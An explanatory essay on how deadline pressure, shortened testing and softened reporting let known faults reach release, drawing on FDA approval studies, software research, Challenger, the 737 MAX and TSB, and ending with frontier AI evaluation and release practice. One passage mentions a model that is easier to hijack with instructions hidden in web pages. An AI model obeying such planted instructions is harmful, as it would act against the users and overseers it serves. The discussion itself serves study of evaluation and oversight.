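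The evidence for the companies' methods is weaker than Oakley's confident recommendation suggests. GAO chose companies partly because they were financially successful and ranked highly for innovation, then interviewed them about their practices. Less successful companies may have worked the same way. Some weapons are also hard to reduce to a minimal version that is still useful. An interceptor without reliable guidance, for example, has little value.

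Few Pentagon programmes have tried the full approach. Most told GAO that they were using designs with replaceable parts, which the law generally requires, but few planned to produce a minimum viable product. Some programmes on the middle-tier route planned to spend its full five years on prototypes and at least another five on further development.

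## What does schedule pressure do to testing?

Short cycles and proven technology make testers more likely to finish before the release decision, but a fixed deadline can still leave them too little time. The effect of deadline pressure is hard to measure because late projects usually have other problems too. Some of the most careful studies are of drug approvals, where researchers can find out when each decision was due and what happened to the drug afterwards.

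### Medicines approved just before a deadline

Before 1992 the FDA had no deadline for deciding whether a new drug could go on sale. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let it charge companies for reviews, and in return it agreed to finish nine out of ten on time. Reviewers had 12 months for a standard drug (10 after 1997) and 6 months for a priority drug, one that improved significantly on existing treatments or had no satisfactory alternative. If the agency missed its target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

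These deadlines limited the time reviewers had to examine the results, consult outside experts and agree on the label, which tells doctors the dose, the risks and who should not take the drug. They did not shorten the clinical trials, which companies finish before they apply. Even after a thorough trial, a rushed reviewer could approve too high a dose or leave out a warning.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had more safety problems than other drugs. They looked at withdrawals, discontinued forms of a drug, and new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA staff found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains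 Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the original study, 14% of drugs approved near the deadline were withdrawn or received a black-box warning, against 3% of the others. After the corrections, the figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

Those percentages correspond to problems with about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. The odds of a problem (the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it does not) were about 3.4 times as high near the deadline, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 7.9. With so few cases, a few errors in the count can change the conclusion. If 3 of the 13 problems did not belong in the count, and the researchers had missed 3 among the other drugs, the ratio would fall to 1.9 and the interval would include 1, the value that indicates no difference.

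Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checking whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions. They used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. A priority drug under a deadline, if still waiting, was eight times as likely to be approved in month 6 as in month 4. By month 8 the chance had fallen almost twelvefold. Drugs from before the deadlines showed no such peak. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after it changed to 10.

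They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. The sample contained 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors:

| Later event | Odds ratio, near the deadline against other times | 95% confidence interval |
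|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts. The estimate for withdrawals is so imprecise that the true ratio could be modest or very large, and the result for discontinued forms could easily be due to chance.

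Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the last steps of the review suffer most. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines led them to rush the label at the end. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside experts. Drugs approved just before the deadline may have been even less likely to, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

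### What survives the dispute

FDA staff objected again in *Time Enough for Safety*. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis contains clear errors and omits obvious confounders, which are factors that affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it later proves to be. For example, a drug with a worrying trial result might keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also harm patients later. After the three corrected the data and added other variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA staff have an interest in defending the agency's reviews, but they also know its records well.

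Carpenter and colleagues had tried to solve this problem by matching drugs with similar characteristics. They also compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs that had taken about as long to review before deadlines existed, and reported that the comparison supported their finding. Neither method can account for a difficulty that only the reviewers knew about. But losing statistical significance does not show that the effect is zero, especially when serious problems are so rare.

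Later studies have not settled the question. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority review and an existing black-box warning predicted later safety problems, but other easily measured information from the review generally did not. They suggest that reviewers might not have been able to prevent these problems. That is possible, but a reviewer with more time might notice something that is hard to record in a database.

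Patient Care Online summarises a study of 222 new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010, of which 71 had a later safety event. Approval near a deadline was associated with more events. This supports Carpenter's finding, but his sample probably included many of the same drugs. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. But the law brought in money for reviewers as well as deadlines, so better staffing could have offset the effect of haste.

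A different kind of deadline, set by the calendar, provides useful evidence because it doesn't depend on when a company applied for approval. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues attribute these increases to officials trying to finish pending work. They know of no agency with a formal quota for December, and the FDA counts its approvals by a fiscal year that ends in September.

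After adjustment for disease and year, drugs approved in December had about 23% more reported adverse effects in the United States (95% interval roughly 0% to 51%) and 18% more in the European Union (6% to 32%). The difference remained after adjusting for use in the United States, where more widely used drugs would generate more reports. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for a lenient December review, because drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports than others. In years when a larger share of approvals came in December, the average number of reports per December drug was higher.

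Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate is much less reliable than their count of approvals because it relies on doctors, patients and companies reporting deaths that they only suspect a drug caused. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from earlier approval. If regulators are usually too cautious, the benefits of a faster review could outweigh the harm from extra side effects.

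Deadlines clearly affect when regulators make decisions. Regulators probably miss some safety problems when they hurry, since two kinds of deadline show a similar pattern and the December results do not depend on the disputed data. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the claim that approval near a deadline triples the risk is based on only about two dozen drugs.

### Why developers take shortcuts

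Software developers can often hide the effects of haste, at least for a while. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models a developer who cares about quality but fears that missing a deadline will damage her career. If a task is harder than expected, she can finish late or take a shortcut, such as leaving out a check whose absence her manager is unlikely to notice.

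Managers often respond by adding slack to their estimates. Austin shows that this does not always preserve quality. Some tasks will overrun even a generous schedule, and a developer who misses a deadline that most of her colleagues meet may look particularly incompetent.

He also finds that sufficiently tight deadlines can eliminate shortcuts. The publisher, INFORMS, used this result as the title of its announcement, *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001). Suppose that doing poor work bothers a developer as much as losing 3 points of reputation. If most of her colleagues finish on time, she would lose 5 points by being late, so she takes the shortcut. If the deadline is so tight that nearly everyone misses it, being late reveals little about her ability and she would lose only 1 point, so she does the work properly.

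This works only if managers forgive lateness, and they then need a separate, realistic forecast of the finish date. It is also a poor argument for a tight launch date. If a company has promised customers a product by June, missing the date harms the company even if every developer is late.

### How testers lose their time

Because testing usually comes last, it absorbs delays from all the earlier work. Suppose a company plans 32 weeks to build a product and 16 weeks to test it. If building takes 44 weeks and the release date stays the same, 4 weeks remain for testing. A 38% overrun in building has then cut testing time by 75%.

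In the earlier example of a product with 100 faults, testers would find about 80 in 16 weeks but only 33 in 4. More faults could remain in practice, since a product that took longer to build than expected may also contain more faults than expected. A manager who sees a list of 33 faults instead of 80 may take the shorter list as evidence of a better product.

Managers can fit testing into the remaining time by dropping tests or by running tests in parallel that they had planned to run one after another. Long endurance tests are tempting to drop because cutting one saves the most time. Running tests in parallel works well if the tests are independent. But if one team finds a fault and programmers fix it, the other team's results apply to an old version. A crash can also stop both teams from reaching other faults that they would have found by testing in turn, with the crash fixed in between.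 Evaluators of an AI model can face the same choices when training finishes late and the launch date does not move.

The person who decides whether to release the product may not realise how much testing has been cut. A plan with ten completed tests looks much the same whether testers ran each one for a week or a day. The decision-maker can therefore have a false picture of the product even if no one conceals a result.

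### Work that only looks finished

This hidden problem is called undiscovered rework in system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities build up and run down over time. The term means work that people count as finished but will have to do again. The consultant Kenneth Cooper developed the idea around 1980 to explain delays and cost overruns in naval shipbuilding.

Suppose a project has 1,000 tasks. The team completes 100 a month and gets 80% of them right, but nobody tests the work until every task is done. After nine months the manager reports that the project is 90% complete, but only 720 tasks, or 72% of the project, are correct.

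After ten months, reported progress reaches 100%, and testing then reveals 200 faulty tasks. Redoing them takes two months and leaves 40 faulty, because the team also makes mistakes in repairs. Redoing the 40 leaves 8, and so on. The project is finished after 12.5 months, so the team spends a fifth of that time on work the manager had already reported as done.

Pressure can make people work faster and also make more mistakes. The following table compares the original pace with two invented levels of pressure. For simplicity, testing takes no time and finds every fault in each completed round of work:

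| | Original pace | Moderate pressure | Heavy pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed a month | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Share done correctly | 80% | 78% | 60% |
| Month when all tasks appear finished | 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Faulty tasks at that point | 200 | 220 | 400 |
| Faulty tasks left at month 10 | 200 | 142 | 280 |
| Month when all tasks are correct | 12.5 | 11.7 | 13.9 |

Under heavy pressure, the project seems to be almost two months ahead, but it finishes more than a month late. If the company releases the product at month 10 regardless of its condition, heavy pressure leaves 80 more faulty tasks in it than the original pace would. Moderate pressure leads to an earlier finish and a better product, because the team uses some of the time it saves to make repairs.

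In real projects, developers may build new parts on top of faulty ones and later have to redo both. Testers also miss faults, especially when they have little time. Cutting testing therefore postpones rework, some of it until after release, when users have already encountered the faults and repairs may require a retrofit.

### Can pressure help?

The table shows a U-shaped curve, in which a project under moderate pressure takes less time than one under very little or very heavy pressure. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, found this pattern in data from software projects, for both time and effort. They found no significant effect on quality.

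Nan and Harter (2009) tested the idea again in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*. They predicted a U-shape for both schedule pressure and budget pressure, which comes from a budget smaller than the expected cost. They found it for budget pressure, but found no significant U-shape for schedule pressure. The case for a moderately tight deadline is therefore weaker than the 2003 result suggests. A moderately tight budget may help for a different reason, such as discouraging people from adding unneeded functions.

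The broader research is less favourable to pressure. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the repairs take. If pressure saves a team ten working days but adds 20 faults that each take half a day to fix, the team gains no time, and if there are more faults or the fixes take longer, it loses time.

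This may help explain a disagreement that Kuutila and colleagues describe. Studies tend to find that people are more productive under time pressure, but most cost-estimation models assume that compressing a schedule increases total hours. Both could be right if the studies measure how quickly people finish a task and the models include later repairs.

Observational studies of software have the same weakness as the weapons reviews. Managers do not set deadlines at random, and hard projects tend to be both late and faulty. Kuutila and colleagues report that time pressure usually comes from cost estimation errors. A difficult project that planners underestimated would probably have had many faults even with a later deadline.

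Researchers can avoid this bias by running experiments that assign deadlines at random. But an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot reproduce a year in which faults accumulate, developers build on them and testers run out of time. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how individuals work in a hurry than about what happens when a large project loses its final months of testing.

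Short development cycles could reduce the problem by exposing faults sooner, but they also create more deadlines. *Under Pressure* uses a system dynamics simulation to compare cycle lengths in agile software development, in which teams repeatedly build and test small additions to a product. Very long cycles and monthly ones both produced large swings in schedule pressure, with worse quality, higher costs and later completion. Cycles of two to three months did best. In a very short cycle, the team has little time to recover from one deadline before the next. The best length depends on the simulation's assumptions, so a company would have to learn from its own projects how short a cycle can be before testing suffers.

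## Why do known problems fail to reach the person who decides?

When testers run out of time, the decision-maker lacks results. But she can be just as badly informed when the results exist, as with the jammed valve that a technician recorded but never mentioned. News of a problem usually has to pass through several people before it reaches her, and each has some reason to soften it or keep it to themselves.

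### Who keeps bad news back?

Most of the research comes from software projects. Senior managers can take weeks, months or years to learn that a large project is in trouble, according to *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, an experiment on people's willingness to report bad news.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, built a model of people's reluctance to report bad news and tested it in an experiment. They varied how much damage the project's failure would do, and looked at reporting both inside and outside the organisation. In their model, people who think that bad news ought to be reported feel more responsible for reporting it, and so are less reluctant to do so. Other researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed the link between thinking the news ought to be reported and feeling responsible for reporting it, but only for reporting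 inside the organisation. They also found that people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, the opposite of the original result. One possible explanation is that people who feel responsible for the news also expect to be blamed for it.

Other research also supports fear of blame as an explanation. *Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007) describes how people become more reluctant to report bad news when doing so carries personal risk, and notes that those who report it often lose face.

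The best-known estimate of how often reports mislead comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007). According to *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*, more than 60% of the reports in the study were biased, generally towards optimism. The figure includes some reports that made a project look worse than it was, and it does not measure how often a biased report changed a decision.

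*Biased project status reports* surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on government systems and found that bias was more likely in large, important and weakly controlled projects. Executives therefore tend to get the least reliable reports on the projects where a mistake would do the most harm.

Keil, Smith and two colleagues later reviewed 14 studies from 15 years of this research. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders* quotes their conclusion that complex projects "fail one day at a time", usually after many warning signs. At least one of the four took part in each study, so the studies are not fully independent.

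### How a warning shrinks on its way up

A warning can disappear even when every report is true. Suppose a tester writes that a pump ran 40 times without failing, but never in a hot room. Her manager reports that it passed 40 runs, and the director reads that testing is complete. The director doesn't know that the pump was never tested in a hot room, or that a pump with 40 clean runs could still fail about 7% of the time.

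Bad news is also less likely to reach the decision-maker when it passes through more people. If each person has an 80% chance of passing it on, it has a 51% chance of getting through three handovers.

Many companies summarise progress in colours, green for parts on track and red for parts in trouble. Suppose managers rate a part green if they are 90% sure it will work. If a product needs ten such parts, and they fail independently, it has a 35% chance of working, but the director sees ten parts rated green.

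Optimistic reporting makes a green report even less informative. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 30 are in serious trouble. The managers of the 70 sound projects all report green, and so do half of the managers of the troubled ones. Of the 85 green projects, 15 are in serious trouble, so a green report lowers the chance of serious trouble only from 30% to 18%.

Another filter is the burden of proof. Normally the people who want to release a product have to show that it is ready. If the people who want to stop the release have to show that the product will fail, every missing test counts in favour of release. An engineer who suspects a 5% chance of disaster cannot prove that the next use will end in one, because it probably won't.

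Once a company has publicly announced a June release, going ahead needs no further explanation, but anyone who objects has to justify breaking a promise to customers as well as describe the fault. People who are unsure about a problem may wait for better evidence, and by then the product may be on sale.

Sometimes the warning reaches the decision-maker, who overrules it. In 2025, OpenAI released an updated ChatGPT model even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. That is a failure of judgement rather than communication, though the two can be hard to separate in practice.

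### Challenger: a warning that stopped halfway

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in its right solid rocket booster had failed. The boosters were built in segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping.

Approval for a shuttle launch passed through four levels. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified them to project managers at NASA's Marshall centre. They reported to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the programme, and he reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how information about the O-rings got lost between these levels.

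Some of the information about how cold affected the O-rings was lost on its way to NASA headquarters a year before the Challenger accident. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight, and engineers afterwards found soot that had blown past the first ring. An 18-page briefing for a review at Marshall stated that low temperature had made this more likely. By the time the review reached headquarters, a single chart had replaced the 18 pages. The chart did not mention temperature. It described the risk as acceptable, partly because the joint had a second ring, even though since December 1982 NASA had officially classified the joint as having no backup.

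That summer Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal "launch constraint" after finding that an O-ring in another joint had never sealed. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required managers to report constraints to Aldrich's level, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one.

The tracking system also became unreliable. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this an error and blamed it for the constraint's absence from Challenger's readiness review, but the final review took place on 15 January, eight days before the closure.

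The evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. In a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C). Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so the cold did not seem to be the explanation.

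That objection was persuasive because the managers were comparing only the flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later counted all of them:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 |

The seven damaged flights show no clear pattern on their own, since they range from 53°F to 75°F. The pattern appears when the 17 undamaged flights are included, because all of them were warm. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it is easy to choose a favorable dividing line once the results are known. The table also can't show how the rings would behave at 26°F, far below the temperature of any earlier NASA flight. But it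 would have answered the objection about the warm flight, and it required no new test.

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delaying the Challenger launch, could not quantify the danger. He testified that his side had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, had first presented the recommendation to wait. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said of the call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. During a private break in the call, a colleague asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers and faxed NASA a signed approval.

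Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. About fifteen minutes after the conference call ended, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to tell him that rough seas were driving back the booster recovery ships and that NASA might lose some parachutes. Neither mentioned the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the question belonged at his level, because the launch broke no formal rule and his team settled many problems that never went higher.

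Aldrich, Moore and two other senior launch officials said they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Two details complicate that conclusion by showing that senior officials can receive the facts and still not act if they also receive reassurance. In August 1985, headquarters received a full briefing on O-ring damage. The Commission considered it detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight, but the briefing recommended continuing to fly. On the morning of the launch, Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. He did nothing because he had also seen the signed approval.

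### The 737 MAX: a review of an earlier version

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the new aircraft in March 2017, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

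In both accidents, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, a flight-control function that automatically pushes the nose down. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, compiled a timeline of how the aircraft was approved (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020).

Early in development, Boeing indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, and the FAA did not review it in detail. In 2016, when the aircraft was already in flight tests, Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down in some conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the inspector general found Boeing sent the FAA no documents about the change. The FAA therefore decided how closely to examine MCAS based on a weaker version than the one airlines received.

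The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. According to Insurance Journal (2020), he blamed this "varied understanding" of the final design among FAA offices on poor communication within the agency and between it and Boeing.

Shortly after the change, an FAA official agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals without knowing how powerful it had become. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the system. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* explains that Boeing aimed to spare pilots of earlier 737s from simulator training, as Southwest Airlines, an important customer, had demanded.

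Testing did not keep up with the design. Some of the last flight tests of the controls, in late 2016, used the older, weaker version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

It is less certain that full disclosure would have prevented the crashes. Reviewers would still have had to challenge Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, which the House staff considered faulty. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA test pilots learned of the change in the summer of 2016, but this did not lead to a new assessment. The test pilots were not responsible for that assessment, however. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the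 Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the regulations, but the House staff argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the regulations were inadequate. The staff also concluded that Boeing's chief project engineer on the 737 MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, so the lack of understanding was not limited to the FAA.

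### TSB: the data centre that nobody tested

TSB, a British bank, moved its five million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. TSB's Spanish parent company, Sabadell, owned the platform, and Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS built and ran it. Every balance transferred correctly, but many customers could not access their accounts. QA Financial reports that about 1.9 million customers were locked out and that the failure cost TSB an estimated £330 million.

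Two data centres were supposed to share the traffic. The specification required them to be identical, but engineers had configured parts of them differently. The bank had tested the new platform under heavy load at only one of them.

An inquiry by the law firm Slaughter and May, commissioned by TSB's board and quoted in Tech Monitor, concluded that testing only one data centre had made the fault "impossible to identify" before the move. The bank had no separate environment for load tests and had reserved the other centre for live services. When tests of internet banking missed their target load, the bank lowered the target. Anyone who later saw only that the tests had met their target would not have known that they had missed the original one.

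In February 2018, two months before the move, staff decided to leave one centre out of the test. Geldards' *TSB fined £48.65m by the FCA and PRA for operational resilience failings*, a law firm's summary of the regulators' findings, states that they made this decision outside the proper governance forum. Including the centre would probably have revealed the fault.

According to TSB (2019), the board had written assurances from executives and suppliers, nine successful dress rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. This evidence was substantial, but little of it could show how both centres would cope with millions of people. The pilot group was about one three-thousandth the size of the customer base, so it could reveal a wrong balance or a broken payment form far more easily than a shortage of capacity. QA Financial reports that more than 2,000 defects were outstanding, but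 the board learned of only about 800.

TSB was working to public dates. Sabadell originally planned to complete the move by the end of 2017, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), but in September of that year TSB announced that it had postponed the move to the first quarter of 2018. As the second date approached, staff had an obvious reason not to ask for a third. But one centre was already in live use, which made it harder to test, and the bank might have chosen not to test it even with more time.

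Paul Pester, TSB's former chief executive, told the BBC that SABIS had "rolled the dice" and that he and the board would never have gone ahead had they known (*TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). Pester had his reputation to protect, but the regulators also found that important changes to testing had bypassed the board. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* notes that the regulators still criticised the board for not challenging the programme enough. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers and had never managed so many British subcontractors, so the board had reason to question its assurances.

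The PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, then TSB's chief information officer. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, explained that he had not sufficiently considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready. An executive who passes on a supplier's assurances without checking them can mislead a board in good faith.

### Do warnings only look clear afterwards?

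An obvious objection to all three inquiries is that investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they find the one memo that was right and never see the hundreds about problems that came to nothing. Even *Managing migration and go live risk* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), which draws lessons from TSB's failings, acknowledges the role of hindsight.

Mulloy's defence was of this kind. His team worked on many problems that never reached Aldrich, and the shuttle had flown 24 times. If each launch had 50 open concerns, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal, delaying a day for every concern would hold the shuttle for 50 days to remove a total risk of about 0.5%. A manager who reported all 50 with equal urgency would also make an important one harder to notice. Managers therefore have to filter concerns, and they will sometimes leave out one that matters.

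The officials' testimony is weak evidence against this reply. Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, and Pester made a similar claim about TSB. Both spoke after the failure, when no one would have admitted being willing to take the risk.

Documents written beforehand are better evidence because investigators do not have to imagine what an engineer might have noticed. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failure of the booster joint could cause "loss of human life", and asked for a team to work on it. In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" Even so, one would have to count equally grave memos about parts that never failed to know how seriously managers should have taken these.

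How much delay a warning would cause also affects whether decision-makers act on it. In the first call on the eve of the launch, Thiokol suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy feared that a permanent 53°F rule might prevent launches until April, but NASA could have postponed one flight by a few hours without adopting such a rule. If losing a shuttle was 10,000 times as bad as a short delay, waiting was worthwhile even if only one such warning in 10,000 proved correct.

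The excuse that a problem was obvious only in hindsight is least convincing where the rules of the time already required someone to pass the information on. NASA's procedures required staff to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level whether or not anyone expected an accident. TSB had a forum for decisions about the scope of testing, and staff bypassed it. Staff could have followed these rules without picking out the one true warning from hundreds of false ones. One of TSB's data centres had never carried a full load, and Boeing had strengthened MCAS after the FAA decided how closely to look at it. These were facts about what had been tested, and a decision-maker could have asked for them before approving anything, without foreseeing a failure.

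## How do development, testing and use overlap in frontier AI?

Like the FAA's reviewers, testers of frontier AI often work on a product that is still changing, because developers test a model while still training it. A developer's own staff may also start using the model before the tests end.

### From training to updates

A developer begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later training turns it into an assistant, for example by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems prefer. From then on the phases run into one another:

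| Phase | What the developer does | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Teaches the model to predict text | Evaluation and use of the previous model |
| Later training | Rewards useful and safe answers | Tests of successive checkpoints |
| Evaluation | Measures abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Later training, use by staff |
| Safeguard building | Adds filters, monitoring and limits on access | Evaluation, which shows what the safeguards must stop |
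| Internal deployment | Lets staff use the model | Evaluation and safeguard building |
| Limited preview | Gives access to selected outsiders | Further tests and stronger safeguards |
| Public release | Opens the model to customers | Training of the next model |
| Updates | Changes the model or its safeguards | Use by all customers |

A limited preview can benefit outsiders as well as the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Selected partners had been using it to find and fix bugs before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The increase suggests early access helped defenders,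 although other AI models may have found some of the bugs.

Development continues after release, and the updated model sometimes keeps the same name. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024 and released another version that November. A customer who had read an evaluation of the May version would have needed to check whether it still applied to the November one.

### How Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6

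Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes in unusual detail the decision to release the model, which came out on 5 February 2026. Evaluators tested several checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots, for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research. Some had gone through safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions that had no safeguards and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so evaluators could measure the model's abilities without refusals getting in the way. They also tested the final release candidate.

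The checkpoints had different strengths. Some did better on weapons-related science and others on hacking or working autonomously, so Anthropic included every score that any checkpoint had achieved in its assessment. With invented scores, taking the highest in each area works like this:

| Checkpoint | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 62 | 48 | 40 |
| Later | 55 | 57 | 44 |
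| Final candidate | 58 | 54 | 47 |
| Score used in the assessment | 62 | 57 | 47 |

When evaluators test several versions of a model, the highest score is a safer guide than the last one, because an ability that seems to fade during training may come back with a better prompt. But taking the highest score cannot correct a weakness that all the tests share. On one automated task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with Anthropic's standard tools. If evaluators had tried only the standard tools, every checkpoint would have looked weaker than it was.

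The highest score is also less useful for judging safeguards or behaviour, because a refusal by an early checkpoint does not protect people who use the final one. Anthropic reported results from the version it released unless it specified otherwise.

The specialist teams summarised their findings in a report, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critical review of it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, and to the chief executive. Evidence kept arriving during this process, so the specialists issued a final version of the report and the reviewers commented again. The two officers then decided which level of protection the model required, and Anthropic released it under the third level of its safety standards.

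Part of that decision depended on judgement. A stricter rule applies to models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could easily rule this out for models with low enough benchmark scores, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied more on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools. The survey was small, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

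Anthropic could ask them because its staff had already been using Opus 4.6. It also studied an external pilot whose users had opted in, and engineers under time pressure used the model to repair the tests meant to evaluate it. Internal deployment therefore supplied some of the evidence for the release decision, much as an early production batch can reveal problems that designers missed. People had also begun to rely on the model before Anthropic formally decided whether to release it.

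By May the process had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that periodic Risk Reports now cover all the company's models together, while a system card describes what a new model changes. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about how the new model affects risk. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed, so the company did not raise its estimate of the most serious risks.

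Assessing the stronger model first saves work, but only for risks that grow with ability. Opus 4.8 was more capable than Opus 4.7, but in several settings it was somewhat easier to hijack with instructions hidden in material such as web pages. Ranking the models by capability would not have predicted this weakness. In practice, added safeguards removed this difference between the models.

### Where the comparison with weapons holds

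The comparison is strongest for the information decision-makers have. Engineers keep changing both kinds of product during testing, so a result may describe an earlier version. Like the F-35 simulations, evaluations of AI models substitute for real use, and developers learn how good a substitute they are only when real use begins.

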